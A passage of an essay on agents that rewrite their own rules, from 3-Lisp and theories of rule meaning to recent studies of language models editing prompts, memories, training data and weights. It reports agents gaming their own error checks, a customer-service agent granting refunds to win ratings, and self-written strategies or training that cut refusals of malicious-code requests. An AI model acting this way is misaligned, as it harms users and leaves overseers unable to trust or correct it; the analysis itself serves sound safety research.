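The importance function does nothing until an interpreter runs it. If the robot can also rewrite that interpreter, the same problem arises one level up. In the thesis proposal *Reflexive Interpreters*, Doyle (1978) planned to build such a system. Its interpreter would be written in the language it interprets, so that the system could reason about its own workings as it reasons about anything else. Doyle preferred this to a hierarchy of languages, each describing the one below, because a program working in one language might not easily access knowledge expressed in another.

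Smith took a similar idea much further in a 1982 MIT dissertation, which introduced 3-Lisp, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. Lisp programs have the same form as data, so one program can easily inspect or construct another. A user's 3-Lisp program runs at level 0. The interpreter that runs it, called the *reflective processor*, is also a 3-Lisp program and runs at level 1. A second copy of the processor runs the first from level 2, and so on without end.

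A program can also use a *reflective procedure* to run its own code at the level above. This procedure receives the expression the processor was about to handle, the current values of the variables, and a representation of the remaining work. For example, a user can define a procedure called QUIT that returns an answer but never continues with the remaining work, which shuts down one level of the tower. Even "if" is a reflective procedure, and users can define their own version. A robot written in 3-Lisp could therefore alter the scores its importance function produces by changing what "if" does, without editing the function's text.

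*The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1984) explains how a finite machine can behave as if it were running infinitely many programs at once. At nearly every level, the processor is only running the standard code of the processor below. Des Rivières called such levels "boring". A program's *degree of introspection* is the smallest number n such that every level above n is boring. An ordinary program has degree 1, and a program that also runs its own code at level 1 has degree 2.

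Let G be a conventional interpreter that can run any program of degree 1. The method works as follows:

1. G runs the user's program directly.
2. If the program tries to run its own code at level 1, G works out what state the reflective processor would be in if it had been running the program from the start.
3. G then runs the reflective processor from that state, and the processor runs the user's program.
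4. If the program reaches a higher level, G adds another copy of the processor in the same way.
5. When a level becomes boring again, G removes that copy and takes over its work.

This works because a processor running a program of degree n is itself a program of degree n − 1. With n − 1 copies of the processor in between, G only has to run a program of degree 1. Step 5 matters because each extra copy can make the program many times slower. It is also the most delicate step, since the user's code may have left something at a higher level that takes effect later, so G has to be able to move up again. A program that keeps climbing never finishes, just like an ordinary procedure that keeps calling itself.

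Finite towers are common. A program in the language BASIC may run on an interpreter written in machine language, which may run on a lower-level program in the processor chip. In a draft of the same paper, des Rivières and Smith note that the hardware runs the last program in such a tower, so there is no further question of what runs it. G ends the 3-Lisp tower in the same way, but G isn't one of the tower's levels. The *3-LISP Reference Manual* (1982) acknowledges that the reflective processor doesn't show how 3-Lisp is finite. A 3-Lisp program can inspect as many levels as it likes without finding the interpreter that actually runs it.

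Lewis Carroll described a similar regress in 1895. A tortoise accepts some premises and accepts that a conclusion follows from them, but demands a further rule permitting it to draw the conclusion, then another permitting it to use that rule, and so on. The usual reply is that at some point a reasoner has to act without consulting another rule. Smith suggests that a reflective system needs to do this only "in the limit", because it can always describe one more level explicitly. That is true of the infinite tower, but on a real machine G acts directly after finitely many levels. Wittgenstein's own response to the paradox, in section 201, fits G better. He concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation and that shows itself in what people do.

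G ends the regress, but it doesn't explain what makes an action correct. A faulty chip would end the regress just as well. If it always took the wrong branch of an "if", every level of the tower would do the same, and the levels would still be consistent with one another.

Smith now considers 3-Lisp a failure. It strictly separated what an expression refers to from what the machine does with it. The separation made the language almost unusable and baffled other computer scientists. But Smith still defends the distinction, because a machine works only through what is physically within its reach, while the standards for its work concern the wider world.

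### Meaning fixed by construction

In 1983, Doyle proposed that the way an agent is built can fix the meaning of its rules. Putnam's arguments had raised doubts about whether an agent can directly grasp anything, even its own beliefs. Doyle wanted to guarantee this grasp by building the agent so that its possible states are exactly the admissible ones. A rule about the agent's structure then means what the designer intended, because the agent can't enter a state that violates it.

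This requires a designer's definition and a faithful implementation, and the robot's current state contains neither. The approach works well for the robot's rule about driving. For the importance rule, the result depends on how the designer defines "important": both deletions are correct if it refers to whichever function is in the state, and wrong if it refers to the original function. A designer who defined it by actual harm would get the right answer in both cases, but Doyle's method covers only relations among components and leaves references to the outside world to ordinary logic.

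One of Smith's examples shows why relations among components aren't enough to fix meaning. The philosopher John Haugeland was once registered as a student in a course he was teaching. Suppose a university's database identifies students by one set of numbers and teachers by another. A query to check whether the teacher of this course is also a student in it may return "no", because the two numbers differ. If the numbers mean only what the database does with them, this result is correct, and there is no way to say that it is false.

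The philosopher Mark Bickhard raises the most damaging objection in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*. He argues that a designer's definition gives a symbol meaning only for the designer. The machine doesn't know the definition, or even that there is one. So even if the designer defined "important" by actual harm, the robot couldn't use that definition to choose between the usage version and the closure version.

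### Meaning fixed by dispositions

Perhaps a rule means whatever the agent is disposed to do with it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle analysed beliefs similarly. In 1991 Doyle objected that such dispositions depend on other beliefs and desires. For example, a programmer who believes that a program has a bug will tend to log in and fix it, but not if they think the computer is down or want to be paid for more hours.

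The importance rule has a simpler problem, the same one the diarist had. Once the robot has adopted the usage version, it is disposed to delete the weight limit, so on this view the rule permits the deletion.

A defender can appeal instead to what the robot would do under ideal conditions, with unlimited time and perfect information. The standard then depends on circumstances outside the robot's present state that may never occur. But a robot with the usage version and perfect records would count uses exactly and still delete the weight limit. To exclude this, the defender has to classify the usage version as a malfunction. Kripke argued that we can't tell from a machine's dispositions which of its actions are malfunctions, because that depends on what its designer intended. So the defender still needs the designer's definition.

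### Meaning fixed by role

According to *functionalism*, a component has its content because of the role it plays among other components. Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, give the example of JP-B4, a robot that is leaking oil and has a routine for finding a leaking robot, grabbing it and towing it to the repair shop. If JP-B4 forms the belief "I am leaking oil" and passes the symbol "I" to this routine, it will search for a robot named I and probably report that it can't find one. If the routine instead makes JP-B4 drive itself to the shop whenever it receives the symbol "JP-B4", that symbol refers to the robot in the way that matters, because it is connected in the right way to the parts that produce the robot's actions.

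The delivery robot may also recheck important beliefs regularly, send them to other robots, and consult them before a risky trip. The usage version would disrupt all this, because the robot would send the café's opening time to the whole fleet and cross bridges without checking weight limits. The closure version would disrupt nothing, because no plan uses the old door code. Role therefore distinguishes the two versions, and checking it requires relatively little from outside the present state: a record of the earlier state for comparison, and working connections to the sensors and wheels.

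A standard objection is that somebody has to decide which connections count. If they all do, every new belief slightly changes what "important" means, so the robot's rule keeps changing. But I think a different objection is stronger for an agent that edits itself. The robot can rewrite the other components until they all fit the usage version. It could stop consulting weight limits before trips, then stop rechecking them, and each edit would seem to remove an inconsistency. In the end, "important" would mean "often used", and no component would conflict with that.

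### Meaning fixed by history

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske looked for the standard in the past. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helps explain why hearts exist today. A heart that stops still has that function, so we can call it defective.

In a 1990 article on Kripke's problem, Millikan applied this idea to the rule by which male hoverflies chase females. The fly turns according to how an image moves across its eye. Many rules fit everything hoverflies have done so far, but Millikan argued that only one explains how the fly's ancestors caught females and left descendants. A fly that turns the wrong way breaks this rule, even though it has never represented the rule. Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) gives learning a similar role. If an internal state comes to control an action through learning because it indicates a certain condition,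 indicating that condition becomes the state's function, and the state can then fail to perform it.

Suppose the robot's engineers tried several importance functions and kept the original because robots that used it stopped damaging bridges. The function's purpose is then to prevent damage. The usage version prevents damage poorly, while the closure version prevents it as well as the original and uses less memory. We can therefore judge both versions correctly from the function's history, but the robot's present state may contain no record of that history. Two robots in identical states could even have functions with different purposes, if one robot's engineer wanted to prevent damage and the other's wanted to save memory.

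A well-known objection is Donald Davidson's story of lightning that strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact replica of him. The replica has no history, so on this view it has no thoughts. Copied software is less of a problem, because the copying connects the new robot to the old one's history.

History can also be too vague to settle what something is for. Frogs evolved where most small, dark, moving things were edible insects, so it's unclear whether the frog's visual system is for detecting insects or small, dark, moving things. The engineers may likewise have kept a function that prevented both damage and complaints, without considering cases where one occurs without the other.

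The biggest difficulty for a self-revising agent is that its history continues, so on this account a harmful rewrite can become correct if it lasts long enough for some other reason. Suppose the robot keeps the usage version for years because it makes deliveries faster. Speed then becomes the function's purpose, and the usage version counts as working properly.

### Meaning fixed by errors the agent can detect

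Bickhard wanted a standard that the agent itself can use, and began with Morse code. Three dots stand for the letter S, but only for someone who already understands S. Every code gets its meaning from something already understood, so if all mental representations were codes, the most basic ones would have no source of meaning. They could be defined only by "X stands for whatever X stands for", which gives X no meaning. Bickhard argued that a reliable correlation with something in the world doesn't give X a meaning either, because correlations are everywhere and an agent can't observe, from the inside, both X and the thing it correlates with.

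Bickhard's alternative starts from action. Suppose a system explores its surroundings, ends up in internal state A or B, and pursues its goal by a different strategy in each. Being in A then implies that A's strategy will work here. If that strategy fails, the system can detect the failure and learn from it without a designer or observer to point it out.

Similarly, the robot could treat a low importance score as a prediction that it can do without the belief. After it adopts the usage version, it sends a loaded van to the canal bridge, where a barrier stops the van. If the robot keeps a log of its deletions, it can trace this failure to the missing weight limit and conclude that the score was wrong. Deleting the door code leads to no such failure. This standard also comes from outside the present state, because it depends on what later happens at the bridge.

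The strongest objection is that the robot may be able to rewrite its test for failure too. If it counts a van stuck at a barrier as having arrived, it will detect no error. Bickhard might reply that such a robot wouldn't last, since he traces all functions back to processes that help maintain themselves, as a flame maintains the heat it needs to keep burning. But that makes the robot's survival the ultimate standard, and a robot that forgets a customer's nut allergy could kill the customer without endangering itself.

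A designer can combine history with detectable errors. The robot could store records of past accidents, such as the day a van cracked the canal bridge, along with the beliefs that would have prevented them. It would adopt a new importance function only if the function assigned each of those beliefs an importance of at least 5. This test would reject the usage version and accept the closure version. The interpreter could run the test using only the current state, as Doyle required, but the test would be useful only because the records came from real accidents. Since the robot might edit or misread its records, somebody else should also keep a copy and run the test.

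### Goals in a new model of the world

An agent may also replace the vocabulary in which it expresses a goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and represents temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, in which case it can no longer identify which states satisfy its goal. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

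Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the agent's goal in terms of its sensor readings, which it has no matter which model it uses. De Blanc rejects this because people want the agent to change the world, and an agent with such a goal might manipulate the readings instead.

De Blanc's method translates the new model's states into the old model's. Let U be the utility function on the old states, and let φ assign to each new state a probability distribution over old ones. The utility of a new state is then the average of U over that distribution. To find φ, the method also uses a map ψ in the opposite direction, and tries to make each model able to simulate the other. Write T₀ and T₁ for the effects of an action in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ for the sensor readings they predict. The method looks for maps that bring these approximations as close as possible:

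- ψT₀φ ≈ T₁: translating a new state into the old model, predicting the action's result there and translating back should give the new model's prediction.
- φT₁ψ ≈ T₀: the same should hold in the other direction.
- A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ψ ≈ A₀: translated states should predict the same sensor readings.

De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten searches produced the map below. The last column shows the result of applying the same map to a different goal, which values the old cells at 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right.

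| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility for the original goal | Utility for the graded goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent should therefore still go to the right end, as most people would expect. The method does not use the cells' names and instead identifies the right end by its role in the model. Its fixed reference points are the agent's sensors and actions, which de Blanc assumes stay the same. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and leaves open what to do when the sensors or actions change.

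Another problem arises when the new model includes a distinction that the old one lacked. Suppose the robot's old model has a single state for "parcel delivered", while the new one has separate states for delivery to the customer and delivery to an impostor. If both produce the same sensor readings and have the same later effects on the robot, the map will presumably translate both as "parcel delivered" and give them equal utility, even though the customer would not value them equally.

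*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) takes a different approach to changing models. It represents the world as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and splits the utility function into one term for each variable, conditional on that variable's direct effects. When the graph changes, the agent has to revise only the terms for variables whose direct effects have changed.

For instance, the robot's graph might have an arrow from "overloaded van on the bridge" to "late parcel". The robot then learns that overloaded vans can crack the bridge, which also delays parcels. It adds the variable "cracked bridge", which needs a new term. It also has to revise the term for the overloaded van, which now has another direct effect, but can keep the term for late parcels.

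This takes less work than translating every state, but it works only if the old variables are still in the new graph. The agent that has replaced atoms with quantum physics may have no old terms to keep. The decomposition identifies which terms the robot has to supply but doesn't determine their values, so the robot still has to find out how bad a cracked bridge is, apart from the late parcels. De Blanc suggested studying how people handle such cases, since they also have to reinterpret their values when their understanding of the world changes.

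## What happens when language models are governed by written specifications of themselves?

The delivery robot used a short function to decide which beliefs were important. If a language model controlled the robot, its designers could write "keep every important belief" in a text file and let the model decide which beliefs are important. How the model applies that sentence depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights therefore act as the interpreter of the text, and either the weights or the text can change.

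| What changes | Example | What enforces the text | Whose specification it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | An agent edits its own instructions | The model, whenever it reads the file | The agent's |
| The model | A company trains a model on a written constitution | The company's training process | The company's |
| Both | A model writes its own training data | A training process that researchers designed | Mostly the researchers' |

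An instruction file is a self-specification even if a developer wrote the first version, because the text is part of the agent's state and the agent acts on it. Memory files mostly hold facts and methods, which are beliefs and skills, but they often also contain rules for how the agent should behave. A constitution that a company uses only in training is outside the model's state, so it guides the company as an ordinary specification guides a programmer.

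A model that writes its own training data specifies a change to itself, but the data is closer to a program than to a specification. It determines what the model will train on, while researchers set the standard for what the trained model should be like, usually as a test score.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models the tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation starts. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a version, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared it had finished. Stroganov gave the model no goal in some runs, asked it to make itself happier in others, and asked it for a better version of itself in the rest. Each model did three runs of each kind, 54 in total, normally with a limit of 20 rewrites.

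Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped by themselves in all nine of their runs, usually after a few rewrites. Grok-4 stopped in six, GPT-5.1 in four, Gemini-3 Pro in two and GPT-4o in one. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and it still hadn't stopped. Its prompts stayed at 200 to 300 words, but about 30% of the distinct words in each version were new.

To test whether the rewrites helped, Stroganov sampled the runs in which the model was asked for a better version. The model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. It then compared the two answers in both orders, without being told which was which, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

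| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the Claude models' wins came from their first rewrite, which competed against an empty prompt. But the first rewrite was not reliably better than no prompt, winning only 9 of 16 comparisons across all five models. The samples are small, and since each model judged itself, GPT-4o's twenty ties could partly be due to GPT-4o missing real differences. But GPT-4o had adopted all of those rewrites as improvements, so either its rewriting or its judgement was poor. The models wrote 631 notes on their tests and decisions without mentioning that a single test conversation might be unrepresentative.

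The prompts' stated values were fairly stable, with honesty, clarity and curiosity appearing in most runs of every model. Still, 22 of the 54 runs at some point dropped all their words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. One Claude Sonnet run reduced its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The cut may have had very little effect, because a model that is already helpful from training doesn't need an instruction to help. The prompt is only a small part of what determines the model's behaviour, so its wording, whether kept or lost, is weak evidence of whether the model's values have changed.

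In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated world where water was scarce. Each agent had a profile it could revise and a fixed copy of the original for comparison. In three short trials, only five, two and one of the 25 agents revised their profiles. Revisions were rarer when agents needed more memories before they could reflect.

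In longer trials the agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of which were about self-deception (for example, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy"). The agents may not have become more honest with themselves, because they were prompted to compare two descriptions of themselves, which encourages such statements, and the simulation didn't enforce the boundaries. The fixed copy shows that a profile has changed but, like the robot's copy of its original importance function, it doesn't show which version is better.

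### What repeated rewriting loses

Many agents keep notes on what they have learned and rewrite them after each task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a rewrite lowered an agent's score on AppWorld, a test that uses simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps, the agent's notes contained 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words), and it completed 66.7% of its tasks. At the next step, the agent cut the notes to 122 tokens, and its score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored without any notes.

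ACE instead stores the notes as separate items. The model proposes small additions and corrections, and ordinary code merges them, so the model never rewrites the whole file. Each item has a count of how often it helped or misled the agent, which is a crude version of the reasons that Doyle's program stored for each belief. When the agent learned as it worked, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.5%, compared with 51.9% for a method that rewrites everything. However, AppWorld lets the agent see whether its code worked. On a financial labelling task without such feedback, ACE lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%.

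In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewriting memories does damage even when the experience behind them is sound. They chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and gave it the correct solutions to learn from. The model still solved all 19 when it wrote its lessons from the whole set at once, but only 52.6% after ten rounds of updating them after every puzzle. Some decline was likely by chance because the puzzles were ones the model had already solved, but that can't explain why accuracy fell with only one of the two methods. On a wider set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy over ten repetitions fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% with it.

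More recent models had the same trouble when they could inspect, revise and delete their memory as they liked:

| Model | Without memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four improved and then declined, though Claude Sonnet 5 was still better off than without memory.

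One cause was that lessons lost the conditions under which they applied. In the notation of reason maintenance, the agent stored (A, B, c) and later remembered only c. If the robot shortens "plan a slow route for fragile parcels" to "plan slow routes", every delivery will be slow. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent had solved three times without memory but failed with it. A judge model attributed 52% of these failures to a memory the agent had followed. Some of those memories were wrong, and others were sound advice for a different situation.

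Shortening is not always harmful. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a skill file for spreadsheets that had grown to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including repairs for particular cells. When the agent could consult records of earlier attempts before each edit, the file came to six general rules in 522 words. Whether shortening does harm seems to depend on whether the agent still has the evidence when it edits the lesson. This supports Doyle's view, against Gärdenfors, that recording the sources of beliefs is worth the effort, at least for agents that rewrite their beliefs this often.

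### Memories that change what a rule does

Notes about one subject can also affect behaviour in another. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work on software problems for three rounds and distil strategies from its attempts. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before it had any strategies, and 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent's weights did not change. Adding a sentence saying that the strategies were only for reference raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. The comparison doesn't show whether the strategies themselves caused the change or whether any long text about completing coding tasks would have had the same effect.

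In another of their tests, a customer service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This one misleading case led it to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings, and its unsafe behaviour rose abruptly. The rating measured only part of what the company wanted.

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether restoring an agent's original self-description also restores its original behaviour. That description called for careful answers that acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam, not the agent, replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers. Users then rewarded the agent for speed and confidence over a series of exchanges, which it could store in memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but left the memory in place.

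A judge model scored how strongly the agent's answers to five difficult questions showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the new description and memory, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that remained was therefore

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

The text and the weights had both been restored, but the behaviour had not returned to what it was. So how a model interprets a self-description depends partly on whatever else it reads along with it. If a designer protects the description with a change rule but lets the agent write its own memories, those memories can still change how the agent interprets the description.

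The experiment can't show that the agent *understood* its description differently. Its memories recorded that users wanted quick answers, so it may have understood the description but given more weight to what users wanted. An agent with the same memories and a description that had never changed would have been a useful comparison. Tallam then ran a larger pilot on two other models, using 50 unrelated technical questions and answers as the memory. Again, restoring the description didn't restore the original answers, but Tallam points out that any extra text might have had this effect.

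### Training a model on a constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a long document that describes the values and behaviour it wants from them. This document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists "several Claude models" among its contributors. Anthropic uses it in training to produce synthetic data and to rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026).

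A model can memorize the text of its specification. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of an earlier version of the constitution, which the model had learned in training and not from its system prompt. This doesn't make the constitution a self-specification, because the model might be able to recite the text without using it. To find out whether the model follows a rule or merely obeys it, researchers would have to change that rule alone. This is easy when the rule is in a text file but very hard when it is in the weights, because nobody knows how to alter one remembered sentence and be sure that everything else stays the same.

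In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret unclear passages in the way that makes the document most coherent, based on the wording, Anthropic's stated reasons and Claude's understanding of Anthropic's intentions. A court does something similar when it infers an unwritten limit from a constitution's purpose. Claude models also comment on drafts, but Anthropic decides what to change.

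OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In it, OpenAI ranks instructions by source, with its own above those of developers and users, and asks the model to respect the intent of an instruction as well as its wording. The Spec gives the model no part in amending it. In versions from late 2025, the model may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and from the version of the Spec on which OpenAI trained it, ignoring earlier, later and alternative versions. Each version therefore works like one of Bulygin's momentary constitutions. But a model trained on several versions in succession has only one set of weights, and it may be unable to tell which version a habit came from.

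Using a model to rank responses also means that its interpretation of the specification partly shapes the next model's. Suppose a model interprets "be honest" as permitting flattering exaggeration. If its rankings favour such answers, the next model will learn to give them, and may then rank answers the same way. Because the document hasn't changed and each model interprets it as the previous one did, only someone outside the series, such as a person checking a sample of the rankings, is likely to find the error.

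The wording of the text may also matter. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recommends constitutions that describe who the model is, on the view that "I am risk-averse" is evidence about a whole character, whereas "whenever X happens, I do Y" applies to one situation. This makes self-description hard to separate from self-specification, since developers write the description to make it true.

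### One specification, several readings

If a specification settles how a model should behave, competent readers should agree on what complies with it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested this by giving twelve models more than 300,000 generated scenarios that force a choice between two values, such as profit and fairness. The models diverged substantially in over 70,000 scenarios, and violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common where disagreement was high. Three models also graded answers for compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, and they agreed only moderately with one another.

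The scenarios were meant to be difficult, so these figures are weak evidence of how often models disagree in ordinary use. The twelve models also came from companies with different specifications and aims, so their answers would probably differ even if they all understood each text perfectly. The disagreement among the three graders is better evidence of differences in interpretation, because they all graded the same answers against the same text.

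Some of the disagreement comes from the text itself. The researchers found principles that contradict one another, passages too vague to separate a good answer from a mediocre one, and wording with more than one reasonable interpretation. When two principles conflict, no answer satisfies both, so a model has to use a priority that comes from its weights rather than the text. Developers can add the missing priority once they know about the conflict, and scenarios with high disagreement are a good place to look for one. But models also have to interpret the new sentence, so clearer wording reduces such differences without removing them.

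### Models that write their own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a method that lets a model choose the text from which it learns. It works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a *self-edit*, for example a list of statements that follow from the passage.
2. A training program adjusts the weights of a copy of the model to fit that text.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
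4. If it does well, further training makes the original model more likely to write self-edits of that kind.

The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47.0% after training on self-edits, once it had been trained to write them. These self-edits also worked better than text from GPT-4.1. *STABLE* (2025) points out that successive self-edits can overwrite what the model learned earlier, because SEAL has no check for forgetting, and adds a gate that rejects or weakens harmful edits.

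In SEAL, people still wrote the template that asks for a list of implications. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let a model write its own templates and choose some of the training settings. When the model had a record of its best and worst past templates, it peaked at 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best human template. Without the record, it did about as well as a weaker human template. Either way, its templates soon became very similar, so it stopped exploring. A model seems to learn to carry out a plan for changing itself more easily than it can devise a better plan.

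Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, went further and removed the training program. They gave a model its graded answers to practice problems and let it write code to read and replace its own weights. It could run the edited version a limited number of times to compare it with the original. A model with 27 billion weights submitted an edit in three of eight sessions and withdrew its edit in the other five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%. Part of the gain came because fewer answers ran out of space; on one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times.

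Smaller models from the same family did much worse. One with nine billion weights submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero, even though it had run 18 tests. The larger model did better partly because it acted on its test results.

This is direct evidence that a model can improve its own interpreter. But all eight sessions started from the original weights, and the original model did all the editing and judging. The sessions therefore don't show whether a model that has edited itself would still understand the task the same way, or edit itself equally well a second time.

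Training on self-written data can also change behaviour that the data doesn't cover. Shao and colleagues tested models that had invented coding problems and trained themselves to solve them. Every model's safety scores fell, although the problems contained nothing openly harmful. In one case, extra safety training afterwards raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training. The specification was a score for solving problems. It didn't cover refusing harmful requests, so nothing in the process protected that behaviour.

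### How accurately models describe themselves

An agent that edits itself needs to know what it is like now, and models have some of this knowledge. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models on examples that showed a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles, but never described it. When asked about themselves, the models reported that they liked risk. Models that had learned to write insecure code also reported that they tended to do so. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, and adjusted their predictions when their behaviour changed.

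Models' knowledge of their own workings is patchy, though. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the activity pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials. Earlier that year, Anthropic researchers had traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the total while another works out the last digit. When asked for its method, the model instead described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

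A self-report can also be a phrase the model has learned to produce. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) measured how likely a small model was to complete "As an AI language model, I don't have" with a denial of experience. Training it as an assistant made that completion about 200 times as likely. The model would probably produce the denial without examining itself, whether or not the denial is true.

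An agent with a wrong self-description may try to repair a process it doesn't use. For example, if Claude 3.5 Haiku tried to improve its arithmetic by adding an instruction about carrying digits, the instruction might not affect the pathways it uses to calculate. The agent may also try to repair a fault that doesn't exist. In one of Stroganov's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 asked a test copy of itself what it would change about its prompt. The copy complained that the word "sycophancy" appeared several times, though the prompt didn't contain it, and admitted the mistake only when challenged.

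Mistakes about the effects of an edit are just as damaging. Grok-4 added the words "health literacy" to a list in its prompt and called the result "a genuine step forward". An agent that believes this has no reason to look for a better edit or to stop making edits like it.

An error in a written self-description can also act as an instruction. Suppose the robot's file contains the sentence "I am too cautious with heavy loads", although it often overloads the van. The robot may try to correct the supposed fault and load the van even more heavily. Or it may behave as the sentence describes and become more cautious, which makes the sentence truer than it was. The words alone don't determine which happens, so the robot should weigh its loads before it edits the file.

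### Has the rule changed, or only the behaviour?

The experiments give some support to Bickhard's view that an agent needs to be able to detect its errors. ACE improved an agent that could see whether its code had worked, but made one without feedback slightly worse. Fan and colleagues' larger model improved itself by comparing its answers with known solutions. But an error signal doesn't show whether the agent has misunderstood a rule or merely failed to follow it.

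The experiments also count against the idea that a rule means whatever the model is disposed to do. If it did, the coding agent's lower refusal rate would not be a failure to follow the rule. A history of training on a constitution could provide a standard independent of those dispositions, but that history includes every mistake the graders made.

Nearly all the measurements are of wording or behaviour, and a change in behaviour has at least three possible explanations. The model may read the rule differently, it may read the rule as before but give something else priority, or it may no longer take the rule into account. Tallam's experiment comes closest to separating these explanations. After the restoration, a judge model's score for how well the answers fitted the agent's own description fell from 7.0 to 3.6. By the judge's standard, the agent was violating its description, but nobody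 asked the agent whether it agreed.

A better experiment would ask the robot to judge a fixed list of cases before and after an edit, such as whether deleting the bridge's weight limit would violate "keep every important belief". People would judge the same cases and keep the list where the robot couldn't change it. If the robot's verdicts stayed the same after the edit but it deleted the weight limit anyway, the rule would no longer control its behaviour. If it now judged the deletion acceptable, its interpretation of the rule would have changed, and the people's verdicts would help to show whether the change was a mistake. The method would work only if the robot's verdicts were more than learned phrases and the list included the kind of case that later goes wrong.
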